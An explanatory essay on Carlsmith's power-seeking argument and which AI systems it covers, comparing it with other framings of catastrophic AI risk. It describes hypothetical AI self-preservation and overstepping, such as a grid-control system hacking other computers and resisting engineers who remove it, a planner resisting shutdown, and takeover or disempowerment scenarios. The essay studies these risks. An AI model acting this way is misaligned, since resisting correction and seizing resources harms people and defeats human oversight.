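# Which AI systems the power-seeking argument is about: advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness

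## The three properties and the argument that uses them

The power-seeking argument is a philosophical argument that artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. According to the argument, AI systems that pursue the wrong objectives would find power useful and might take it from people. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review it in *Artificial Intelligence* as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk from AI. Joe Carlsmith (2021) set out a version of it in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Thorstad (2026) criticises Carlsmith's version as a leading formulation of the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

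Carlsmith's argument is only about AI systems with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He calls these APS systems, for "Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware".

### The six premises

The argument is a forecast of what will happen by 2070, and each premise is conditional on the earlier ones. (1) It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. (2) There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. (3) It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input they would meet in use than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. (4) Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and with high impact (Carlsmith suggests more than a trillion dollars of damage in total). (5) This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. (6) That disempowerment is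 an existential catastrophe.

Every premise after the first depends on the class that the first one introduces. The premises about incentives, difficulty and deployment refer to APS systems by name. The disempowerment in premise 5 results from those systems seeking power, and premise 6 is a judgement about that disempowerment. So anyone applying the argument to a particular system has to show first that it is an APS system. Carlsmith notes that systems outside the class might seek power too, which is one reason he treats his estimate of the risk as a lower bound.

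That estimate came from multiplying his credences in the six premises (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%), which gives about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his figure had risen above 10%. He asks readers not to put much weight on the numbers, and his low and high guesses for the premises give totals from roughly 1% to 40%. The first two credences matter for classification. They multiply to 52%, so in 2021 Carlsmith saw a 48% chance that by 2070 APS systems would be either infeasible or not worth building.

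He uses "incentives" in a wide sense. If people will pay for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a table that burns. In the same way, developers might end up with APS systems because the available training methods produce them, or because planning and awareness emerge as by-products in very sophisticated systems. But he gives the most weight to the usefulness of these properties. Running an experiment or selling a product requires foreseeing what an action will lead to and choosing accordingly. He adds that he would be substantially comforted if APS systems turned out to have no special advantage at such work.

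### What the three properties are

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. Carlsmith has in mind scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and strategy in business, war or politics. A system can therefore qualify without being good at everything, which is part of why he did not choose artificial general intelligence (AGI) as his threshold. Many smaller systems working together can also count as one system, as long as the whole can automate the tasks more or less completely.

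Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. A model of the world here is whatever in the system represents how actions lead to outcomes, and an objective is the set of criteria by which the system ranks those outcomes. The objective need not be written down anywhere, and it can be complicated, short-term or changeable. Carlsmith's standard example is a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it. He doesn't require any particular internal mechanism, only something close enough to planning to justify the same predictions about behaviour. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, meets the definition, but a thermostat and a ball rolling down a hill do not, even though each reliably reaches the same end state.

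A planner is strategically aware if the models it uses to make plans represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would happen if it gained and kept power over people and the real-world environment. As a rough guide, Carlsmith suggests that such a planner could answer certain questions about as well as a human can, such as what would happen if it had access to more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. A system that could answer these questions but didn't use that knowledge in its planning would not qualify.

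To see what each property does in the argument, it helps to take them away one at a time.

A system without advanced capability may try to gain power, but people can stop it. Carlsmith similarly says that if he were a great hacker but a poor writer, and sought power through journalism, he would not be much of a threat. To be dangerous, a power-seeking system must be skilled at the kinds of work that actually win power, and it must be using those skills to seek it.

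If a system doesn't plan, the usefulness of power doesn't affect what it does. Power is a means, and the usefulness of a means can affect only the actions of a system that chooses them for their expected results. An encyclopaedia, for example, contains information about how governments fall but doesn't act on it.

AlphaGo plans, and it plays Go better than any human, but it lacks strategic awareness. It models only the game, not the computer it runs on or the people who could switch it off, so it can't plan to take over that computer or resist those people, however good at Go it becomes.

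### Why a planner would want power

The step from planning to power-seeking rests on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that power is useful for a wide range of objectives, so planners with many different objectives will tend to seek it. Carlsmith uses "power" to mean roughly the type of thing that helps many kinds of agent reach many kinds of objective in a given environment, such as money, computing resources and influence over people. Continued existence also counts, since an agent can't pursue its objectives after someone switches it off.

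One of his illustrations is an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, A and B, but a problem with its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. This is already misaligned behaviour, his term for unintended behaviour that comes from a problem with a system's objectives rather than from incompetence. It may do serious harm, but it is not yet power-seeking. It would become power-seeking if the system hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or resisted the engineers who came to remove it from the grid. If the system favoured town B instead, the extra computers and continued control of the grid would be just as useful to it. Systems with opposite aims for the electricity would therefore have reason to take the same two steps, which is what "convergence" refers to.

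Carlsmith borrows a list of such steps from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in turn followed the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. An agent tends to achieve its objectives better if it survives, keeps those objectives unchanged, improves its own thinking, develops better technology and acquires resources.

His own statement of the hypothesis is narrower than the slogan. It covers only APS systems that already misbehave on some inputs, in ways that involve strategically aware planning towards problematic objectives. He says we should expect, in general and by default, some unintended power-seeking from these systems as well. He presents this as an empirical claim that could turn out false. A grid system might plan cleverly in favour of town A but never consider plans to gain power, perhaps because its training had discouraged them. He thinks this is possible but hard to arrange, because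 the system would have to keep overlooking a useful option that it was able to notice.

As evidence, he cites an experiment in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward that depends on the outcome, and training then makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. OpenAI used this method to train two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek in a small world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team was rewarded directly for touching objects, but the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers then learned to get over the barricade with a ramp, and the hiders learned to seize the ramp first and lock it away.

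This evidence is suggestive but fairly thin. Carlsmith says it is unclear how much planning these agents did, and that the trainers were not trying to discourage them from grabbing resources. As far as he could tell, the trainers had built the game to see whether tool use would appear. The experiment therefore supports the claim that controlling objects can help an agent earn reward even when the reward is not defined in terms of those objects, and that agents can learn this through training. It does not show an agent using reasoning to gain power. Thorstad also questions the reasoning behind the argument, objecting that an agent may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it, let alone pursue it to a catastrophic degree. In February 2025, Carlsmith conceded that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work.

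### Why power-seeking differs from a malfunction

Machines often fail, sometimes terribly, and people usually manage to contain the damage. Carlsmith expects power-seeking AI to be harder to contain, and he explains why by comparing it with a nuclear accident. Contamination from a melted reactor is hard to clean up and hard to contain, but it isn't trying to spread and doesn't respond to the clean-up crew. A strategically aware planner with the wrong objectives would respond, because the crew would be an obstacle to its plan, and it might plan better than they do. He considers viruses and other self-replicating things a closer comparison, since selection has shaped them to spread, but they too lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

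The argument relies heavily on the distinction between systems that seek power and systems that do not. If a system does not seek power, the harm it can do is more easily limited by the power it already has, and it will not fight to keep that power when people step in. Carlsmith finds it much harder to see how humanity would fail to notice and correct a problem of that kind before it threatened everyone. He therefore sets aside most of the ways AI can go wrong, including some that may be very harmful, and limits his class of systems to those that could seek power and for which doing so would make sense as a plan.

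### Language models and scaffolds

AlphaGo and the hide-and-seek agents were typical of the systems people argued about when discussions of AI risk turned to machine learning. Today, the hard cases mostly involve language models. A language model is a large machine-learning model trained on an enormous amount of human writing to predict how a text continues. It produces new text by making such predictions repeatedly. Carlsmith's example was OpenAI's GPT-3. Developers now usually train their models further, in part with reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and complete tasks.

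A language model given the opening words of an excellent business plan may well write the rest, but Carlsmith does not count this as agentic planning unless the model chooses its output because that output promotes one of its own objectives.

By itself, a language model only turns text into more text. A scaffold (also called a harness) is the software around the model that gives it tools and memory and calls it repeatedly. When the model writes a command, such as one to run a program or open a web page, the scaffold carries it out and calls the model again with the result. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. The term "AI agent" generally means the model and its scaffold together.

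In 2021, Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness, or both. By February 2025, AI agents had become more common, and he wrote that they already met many of the conditions on agency and motivation that he considers necessary for dangerous power-seeking. He thought it much less clear that they would have enough incentive to seek power.

### The order of judgement

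Deciding whether a system is an APS system takes four steps, and the order matters. The first is to choose the class of systems and be clear about why these three properties are relevant, rather than, say, general intelligence. Someone who starts with a different class will ask different questions about the same system.

"The AI" may refer to a language model alone, the model inside a scaffold, or a group of agents working together, and whether it has the three properties can depend on which is meant. For example, a model with no tools or memory may fail a test that the same model passes inside a scaffold.

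The three tests make sense only after that, and they must all concern the same entity. It would be a mistake to credit a system with the research ability of a thousand cooperating agents but the strategic awareness of just one. The planning test should come before the awareness test, since Carlsmith defines strategic awareness only for planners.

A system belongs to the class only if it has all three properties. If it clearly lacks one, it is outside the class, and if it lacks none clearly but one is in doubt, its membership is uncertain. Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold for advanced capability, and he warns that some systems that meet it may not be very threatening. Placing a system in the class therefore shows only that the argument is about systems of that kind. Someone still has to argue that its objectives are faulty and that it would act on them.

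## Choosing the class of system to analyse

Most writing about the dangers of advanced AI uses a more familiar category than APS systems, such as human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence. Carlsmith considered these terms but decided against them, mostly in footnotes. He wanted a capability condition that covers the systems whose power-seeking would be worth considering as a way nearly all humans might be disempowered, even if only many such systems together posed the danger.

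### The familiar terms

"Human-level AI" has at least three meanings, according to Carlsmith. It can mean a single system that is, in some general sense, as intelligent as a person. It can mean a single system that can do anything a given human can do, which leaves open whether that human is average or the best in the world. Or it can mean a level of automation at which unaided machines do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers. He prefers the last meaning and would choose it if he had to name a precise threshold, but he thinks AI could be dangerous before reaching it. An AI system that could break into almost any computer network, and made plans that took account of what power would bring, would be worth worrying about even if it couldn't teach a class of seven-year-olds, yet an argument about human-level AI would leave it out.

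Some people use "AGI" as another name for human-level AI, so it has the same problem. Others use it for a human-like ability to learn, or for a particular method of building AI systems, and sometimes it means little more than "the big AI thing". These meanings can conflict, because a system may learn quickly before it is good at anything, or perform a thousand tasks superbly even though it stopped learning when its training ended. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) had already criticised definitions of superintelligence for conflating learning with competence, and Carlsmith's condition is about competence only.

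The word "AGI" can apply to systems with very different abilities. On a scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2024, the "Emerging" level covers chatbots with the broad but inconsistent abilities of an unskilled human, while the top level requires outperforming everyone (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*). Two people could therefore agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

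"Superintelligence" is a clearer term, but a system could pose the threat without being superintelligent. In 2014 Bostrom defined it as an intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". Some writers require a system to outperform human civilisation as a whole, a standard that changes as civilisation's abilities change. On either definition, an argument about superintelligence would not apply to a system that surpassed people only at persuasion and military strategy.

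The term "transformative AI" has a different fault, because it describes systems only by their effects. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Humanity's loss of control over its own future would be such a transition, but that is the outcome Carlsmith is trying to forecast, so he needs a description of the systems that might cause it. AI that only designed better crops and medicines might transform the world without ever seeking power.

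The same fault affects the bluntest option, talking about "AI systems that cause an existential catastrophe" without mentioning agency or objectives. Carlsmith agrees that people can do this, but they would still have to explain why anyone should expect the catastrophe. He thinks the strongest explanation is instrumental convergence, which depends on something like planning. He is uneasy about framing his argument in terms of agency because, he says, muddy abstractions about it are one of the most likely ways for arguments like his to mislead.

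The broadest candidate is misaligned AI in general. Carlsmith rejects it because much misaligned behaviour poses no threat to humanity's whole future. The faulty grid controller, for example, can do harm only through its control of the grid, which engineers can take away. The definition of an APS system also has to allow for well-behaved ones. Carlsmith's third premise is about how hard APS systems are to align, and that would not be an open question if all of them were misaligned by definition.

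### A threshold that lets in harmless systems

Ideally, all dangerous systems, and only those, would lie above a capability threshold. Carlsmith has never heard a good proposal for such a threshold and doubts that one exists. One difficulty is that the power a skill brings depends on the system's surroundings. A system that hacks better than any human might gain a great deal of power against human defenders but very little against defenders with equally good systems.

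He therefore leans towards necessary conditions, so a system can meet all three and still be harmless. He also thinks some unintended power-seeking by APS systems would matter little. His example, borrowed from the researcher Ben Garfinkel, is a police robot that pins down the wrong person but otherwise continues to obey instructions.

A low capability threshold makes it easier to believe that APS systems will exist by 2070 and harder to believe that they will disempower everyone. As a hypothetical example, someone who rewrote the argument for much stronger systems might double Carlsmith's 40% for the premise that power-seeking grows into total disempowerment, because stronger systems would be harder to stop. If the higher threshold also halved his 65% for the premise that APS systems become feasible, and nothing else changed, the overall estimate would stay the same. It would be a mistake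 to combine the two versions by taking the 65% for APS systems and then reasoning about disempowerment as though all of them were superintelligent.

Carlsmith's background picture makes this mistake easy to make. He describes a common comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on humans. The argument is that chimpanzees, if they had the choice, should be careful about building humans, and humans should likewise be careful about building agents more intelligent than themselves. He calls this suggestive but far from airtight, since humans can control much of the process by which they build AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He adds that the full picture might require more complete automation of human abilities than his capability condition implies. The comparison therefore gives more reason to worry about the strongest APS systems than about the weakest.

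### Where other writers draw the line

Some of the alternatives are defined mainly by ability. Almost any superintelligent agent in Bostrom's sense would also be an APS system, since planning and strategy are presumably among the domains of interest, but many APS systems would not be superintelligent. In 2021 Karnofsky introduced the term PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". This category would include automated science without a planning agent, but not a system that excelled only at persuasion.

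In 2012, Karnofsky discussed "tool AI". Unlike systems that act in the world, these systems predict what an action would do, or suggest a design, and leave the decision to people. Carlsmith allows that a system that can only answer questions may still be an agentic planner, because even giving information might benefit from plans about which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to pursue. His class of APS systems could therefore include an adviser with no means of acting for itself, though people might find such a system easier to contain.

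Drexler makes a much longer case for thinking about something other than agents. In his model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), developers automate one task after another, including the tasks of AI research. AI technology then improves at an accelerating rate across many separate systems, without any one agent rewriting itself. Together, the services could eventually do whatever people expected from a superintelligent agent, because they include developing new services. Drexler (2019) wrote in *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a January workshop that year, that "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". CAIS still includes agents, but as one kind of product among many.

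In an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Sotala (2020) defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Superhuman translation would count, although it requires detailed knowledge of history, engineering and science. So would a reinforcement-learning agent that works in separate episodes, such as games. Services and APS systems overlap because Carlsmith does not require planning to be open-ended, and a system that plans only after someone gives it a task can qualify. A service that planned military campaigns better than any general, and understood what power would make possible, would be both.

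Drexler and Carlsmith disagree most about whether agents are worth building. One of Drexler's chapters is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". Carlsmith answers that many of Drexler's arguments are about self-improving or "unbounded" agents, and that an APS system need be neither. But he concedes that translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to need planning or strategic awareness, at least at current levels of performance, and that specialised systems in general may need less of both. He also thinks that people have a poor record when they predict that AI will need an ability for a task because humans use it for that task. He considers it possible that APS systems won't be a very important part of an automated economy.

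Drexler expects "ample risks" from services, which could empower bad actors, support seductive and addictive products, or help someone build a dangerous agent. He also says that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need more study. A person who used a non-planning system to design a weapon could do enormous damage, even though the APS argument would not apply to that system.

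*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes that researchers build powerful AI that is not an agent. Its "Scientist AI" would combine a model that generates theories to explain data with a second component that uses those theories to give probabilistic answers to questions. Such a system might do outstanding science and predict in detail how a deceptive agent would seize power, while having no goals of its own. By Carlsmith's definitions, it would lack both agentic planning and strategic awareness, however much it knew.

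Keeping a non-agentic predictor outside the class may be harder than designing it. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user could build an agent around the predictor by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve some goal, acting on the answer and feeding the results back in. Carlsmith also suggests that training a system hard enough on prediction might produce planning inside it without its designers noticing. The Scientist AI proposal includes measures against this, such as using a training objective that does not depend on interactions with the real world and having the system make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist. The paper argues for these measures as part of a research plan and does not report testing them on a finished system.

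Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), which Carlsmith considers the analysis most similar to his own, treats agency as a matter of degree. Ngo lists six traits that make a system more agentic: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. Scale involves caring about large and long-term effects, and coherence involves having consistent goals. Carlsmith requires neither, so a planner with short-term or changeable objectives could be an APS system while rating low on Ngo's list.

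Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic: it can achieve a goal without being told how, it affects the world without a human in between, it acts as if built or trained to achieve a measurable objective, and it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. For example, a user who writes a literature review with a search engine has to type the queries, read the papers and write the text, while a more agentic system would need only the topic. They don't consider a factory robot an agent, even though it may work for a long time without an operator, because its actions affect only the product it is making.

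They chose these characteristics with a wider range of harms in mind than Carlsmith had, including delayed effects on marginalised groups and the concentration of power. Their scale has no capability threshold and no test of strategic awareness, so it can include fairly simple predictive algorithms that change people's interests instead of getting better at predicting them. But a brilliant strategic adviser would rate low for directness of impact if humans had to carry out its plans, though it might well be an APS system.

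Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate each system from 0 to 5 on four scales: autonomy, efficacy (its causal impact, weighted by how much the environment matters), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo gets 3, 1, 2 and 1, and Waymo's driverless car gets 4, 4, 4 and 2. Their profiles are far apart because a car can injure people, while a Go program's mistakes affect only the game. Carlsmith's tests exclude both from the class of APS systems because, as far as he understands these kinds of system, they plan but aren't strategically aware.

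The other two profiles are of language models that are now out of date. ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2, 2, 3 and 3, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 3, 3, 4 and 3. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same model can have a very different profile in a different environment or with different tools, which applies equally to newer models. In contrast, Carlsmith's definition of planning does not depend on what opportunities for action a system has.

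| Category or scale | Includes some systems that are not APS systems | Excludes or gives a low rating to some APS systems |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligent agents | Few, if any | Planners that surpass humans at only a few powerful skills |
| Karnofsky's tool AI | Predictors and advisers that do not plan | Planners that act directly |
| Karnofsky's PASTA | Automated science without a planner | Planners that excel only at hacking or persuasion |
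| Drexler's services | Bounded systems such as translators | Planners with open-ended tasks |
| Ngo's six traits | Agentic systems with modest abilities | Planners with short-term or inconsistent goals |
| Chan and colleagues | Algorithms that shift users' interests | Planners that only give advice |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Driverless cars | Specialised planners with few ways to act |
| Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI | Powerful predictors without goals | All agents |

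### Catastrophe without a power-seeking agent

All the categories so far classify AI systems. Some researchers think this is the wrong place to look, because AI could disempower humanity even if no AI system tried to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. But these institutions also depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably well off. In the United States, about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI replaced most workers, by default they would stop receiving that money and lose much of their influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits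 would have less reason to represent its citizens.

People might notice this and still fail to stop it. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that did not, and the winners could spend their profits on lobbying against restrictions. Attempts to fix the problem could also backfire. If the government supported everyone who had lost their job, people would come to depend on the state as it stopped needing them. Kulveit and colleagues think that people might remain rich while losing their share of economic decisions, or might eventually be unable to afford land, energy and food. In either case, each AI system could be following its instructions exactly.

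Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). On the conventional view, which she calls decisive, the catastrophe is a sudden, overwhelming event. On the accumulative view, smaller harms that people usually call ethical or social risks build up until they pass a critical threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a taxonomy of AI risks, accordingly classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and "multi-agent", with no single agent or event causing it.

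Andrew Critch has argued for several years that researchers should pay more attention to interactions among many AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2023 scenario by Critch and Stuart Russell in which automated companies prefer to trade with each other because the deals go faster. Eventually these companies form a closed "production web" that no longer needs people as workers or customers and has no commercial reason to protect them. In 2024 Critch gave a personal estimate of 50% for the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AGI and goes extinct as a result, in addition to other risks.

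Most of this is an objection to the argument's premises rather than to the APS class. AI systems that ran companies, made investments and drafted laws would probably plan and understand power, so a world of gradual disempowerment might contain many APS systems. But it might lack the unintended power-seeking in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and humanity could end up permanently disempowered, as in the fifth premise, without the cause he describes. The APS class would be too narrow only if systems that don't plan could replace people just as thoroughly, which is roughly what Drexler's model suggests.

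Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because he thinks other failures are easier to limit and correct, but this doesn't fully answer the objection. He expects those failures to do only as much harm as the system's existing power allows, but in the gradual scenario people keep giving AI systems more power, so the possible harm keeps growing. And noticing the problem would not be enough if everyone who tried to correct it lost out to a competitor.

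The gradual scenario also has weak points. It is an argument about incentives, and it assumes that AI will become a better substitute for people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit's group, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption that such accounts share. Drexler thinks competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect the opposite, and Carlsmith leans towards their view because he finds it plausible that slower human participants will increasingly hold back automated systems. If Drexler is right, people could delegate a great deal of work to AI and still make the important decisions.

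Carlsmith's main reply is that he never claimed to cover every route to catastrophe, and he says at the outset that he is examining one version of the worry. This is a fair defence, but it limits how people can use his argument. His probability is not an estimate of the total existential risk from AI, and a finding that some product is not an APS system doesn't rule out that it could help a criminal or contribute to a gradual loss of human control.

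In a footnote, Carlsmith disagrees with Critch, who thinks the focus should be on settings with many people and many AI systems. Carlsmith writes that he would feel substantially better about the situation if researchers could reliably make AI systems behave as their designers intend, but he chooses not to argue the point there. Kulveit and colleagues believe that making systems behave as intended would not be enough. Both claims could be true, since a solution could remove much of the danger and people could still slowly lose influence to systems that do as they are told.

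## Deciding which entity is being judged

Carlsmith's tests apply to "an AI system", but in a language-model product that term could refer to several things. Suppose a manufacturer uses an AI agent to find cheaper suppliers. For three days the agent searches the web, keeps notes and emails factories, signing itself "Max". Whether Max is an APS system can depend on whether "Max" means the language model that a developer trained, this particular run of it, the character who signs the emails, or all the software that keeps the search going.

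### The candidates

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model continues a text. A developer can run thousands of copies of the same weights at once. In ordinary use the weights don't change from one call to the next, so anything a later call needs from an earlier one has to be stored outside the weights and supplied again.

In Max's case, the aim of finding cheaper suppliers is in an instruction the scaffold sends with every call. The weights contribute general knowledge about factories and contracts, and general tendencies such as following instructions. The notes contain the prices Max has been offered so far.

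| Candidate | What would hold its objectives | What would hold its world model | What persists between calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Tendencies left by training | General knowledge from training | The weights, unchanged |
| One running instance or conversation | The instructions and the text so far | General knowledge, plus facts in the conversation | The text, if software sends it again |
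| The persona | The character's preferences and aims | What the character believes | The model's tendency to produce this character, and any text describing it |
| The model with its scaffold | Written goals and task lists, plus the model's tendencies | General knowledge, plus notes, files and search results | Files, stored memory and the program that makes the calls |
| A group of cooperating instances | Shared aims and the assignments members give each other | Each member's knowledge, plus shared records | Shared records, even after a member stops |
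| The group with the humans who direct it | People's intentions as well | People's knowledge as well | People's memories and their organisation |

If someone deletes Max's notes overnight, the model is as capable as before, but Max can no longer tell which factories it has written to. If the developer replaces the model and keeps the notes, the search can carry on. To classify the system, we need to know whether the behaviour depends on the model, the notes or both, but we don't need to decide whether it is still the same Max.

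### Characters, threads and language agents

Several writers have proposed accounts of what people interact with when they use a language model. *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus about models such as GPT-3, compares the model to the laws of physics. The laws of physics determine how a person moves but don't want anything. Similarly, the model determines how a text continues, while the characters in the text may want many things. On this account, a character can have a plan even if the model that produces it has none.

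Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds applied a similar idea to chatbots in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), using the game of twenty questions as an illustration. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object first and sticks to it. A chatbot may not have settled on any object, so if the user asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, it may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies. The model can therefore keep many versions of its character open and narrow them down as the conversation continues. Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023) gives a related account based on make-believe.

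A character's plans can do harm even though they are fictional. If Max plays a ruthless negotiator and the scaffold sends the emails, real factories receive them. Carlsmith's predictive standard also applies to role play, so Max counts as a planner if treating Max as one gives the right predictions. However, the role-play account gives a reason to doubt such predictions when a small change in the text could produce a different character.

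*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, discusses systems in which a scaffold stores beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences and calls a language model to reason about them. On their account, the agent is the whole system, and its goals are in a file that people can read and edit, which they considered a safety advantage. But the file may not contain every objective that affects what the agent does, because the language model has tendencies of its own.

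In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that people interact with "quasi-agents", virtual entities that have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires and are tied to the memory of a particular conversation. He rejects two other candidates, the abstract model and the copy running on a particular piece of hardware. The hardware copy would be an awkward choice anyway, since a provider may process successive messages in one conversation on different machines.

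Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics of interactions with LLMs and sidesteps phenomenology, meaning what, if anything, it is like to be an LLM interlocutor. That is a reasonable complaint about a theory of artificial minds, but it doesn't affect which systems count as APS, because none of Carlsmith's three properties requires consciousness.

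### The Assistant and the model behind it

The most detailed of these accounts is *The Persona Selection Model* by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They build on janus and on Shanahan's group, and do not claim the basic idea as their own. According to them, a model that learns to predict human writing also learns to simulate the people and fictional characters who appear in it. Further training on dialogues then selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. They use "AI assistant" for the whole deployed system, so the character, the language model and the product each have a separate name.

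One experiment they discuss shows why these terms are useful. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also began to say that the United States had 38 states, though it had presumably read about all fifty. On the persona account, the training made it more likely that the Assistant was someone from the nineteenth century, and the model answered as such a person would. An evaluator who tests only what the persona claims to know may therefore underestimate what the model could do in another role.

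Marks and colleagues ask whether the Assistant is the "locus of agency" in an AI assistant. By agency they roughly mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred outcome. This is close to Carlsmith's agentic planning. On what they call the operating system view, the model only runs a simulation in which the Assistant does all the planning. On the shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant for as long as doing so serves those goals.

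Their "router" view lies between the two. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to try different personas until it found one that held the user's attention. Each persona could be sincerely helpful, with no wish to prolong the conversation, but the product would still steer towards longer conversations. Someone who examined only the personas would miss that objective.

The evidence does not settle which view is right. Outside the chat format, the trained models mostly behave like simple text predictors. For example, when given only the text of a request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as though it were part of a programming file. An agent with strong goals of its own would probably show some sign of them outside the chat format too, so this counts against the more extreme shoggoth views.

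Another experiment, by Marks and colleagues, points the other way. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant an easy probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message stopped just before the result, so the model had to write the user's next words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions with different tasks, and with the sides of the coin swapped, the model systematically favoured the task that Claude prefers. Before its dialogue training, the same model usually gave each side about 50%.

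So a preference that seems to belong to the Assistant affected text that the Assistant was not writing. The model itself may have acquired the preference, or it may have learned that coins in stories about the Assistant tend to land the way the Assistant prefers. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations strongly favour any of the views. They point out that planning need not come from imitating people, since networks that started with random weights learned to play superhuman chess and Go without human examples. They expect longer training after the prediction stage to create more opportunities for agency outside the persona, although they hadn't noticed their account becoming less reliable during 2025.

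These accounts can differ on how many agents there are and what each can do. If Max looks for steel suppliers in one conversation and glass suppliers in another, and the scaffold saves both results in a single memory, Chalmers's account suggests two quasi-agents, one for each conversation. Marks and colleagues would find one character appearing in both. For Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, there could be one language agent with two projects, because the memory is shared. If buying for the whole company required information from both searches, the language agent might outperform the best human buyer while neither conversation did so alone.

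### A planner made of parts

All these accounts start with one language model, but a planner can also consist of several different systems. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term strategic planning. One system predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings. Another generates plans that the first predicts will lead to high earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks for other systems to carry out.

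None of the four components needs to be an APS system. The earnings predictor may encode a great deal of knowledge about the world, but it doesn't choose what to do. The plan generator produces plans, but Carlsmith distinguishes producing plans from agentic planning. The legality judge predicts opinions, and the task splitter works on whatever plan it receives. Together, though, they use models of the world to choose plans that should raise earnings and satisfy the judges, and then carry those plans out. Carlsmith says the combination exhibits agentic planning and strategic awareness. If it also outperforms the best human executives at business strategy, it has all three properties.

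Some invented numbers show where the objective is. Suppose the plan generator proposes two plans:

- Plan A is to build a factory. The predicted gain is $2 billion, and the predicted chance that the judges would approve is 90%.
- Plan B is to buy the suppliers that competitors depend on, then cut the competitors off. The predicted gain is $5 billion, and the predicted chance of approval is 10%.

If the software discards every plan with less than a 50% chance of approval, the company builds the factory. If an engineer disconnects the legality judge, the company acts against its competitors. The other three components are unchanged, but the combination has a different objective. An inspector who examined each component separately would find neither objective, because both depend on how the components are connected.

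Plan B also shows how the combination could be strategically aware. The plan involves gaining power over other companies, and it scores highly only because the earnings predictor represents what that power would bring. If the predictor could forecast only the cost of raw materials, the same four components could not detect the advantage of gaining power.

The designers in this example deliberately built an automated planner out of modules. Carlsmith thinks that modular systems interacting in complicated ways might also produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. In either case, showing that each component is harmless by itself would not establish that the whole system is harmless.

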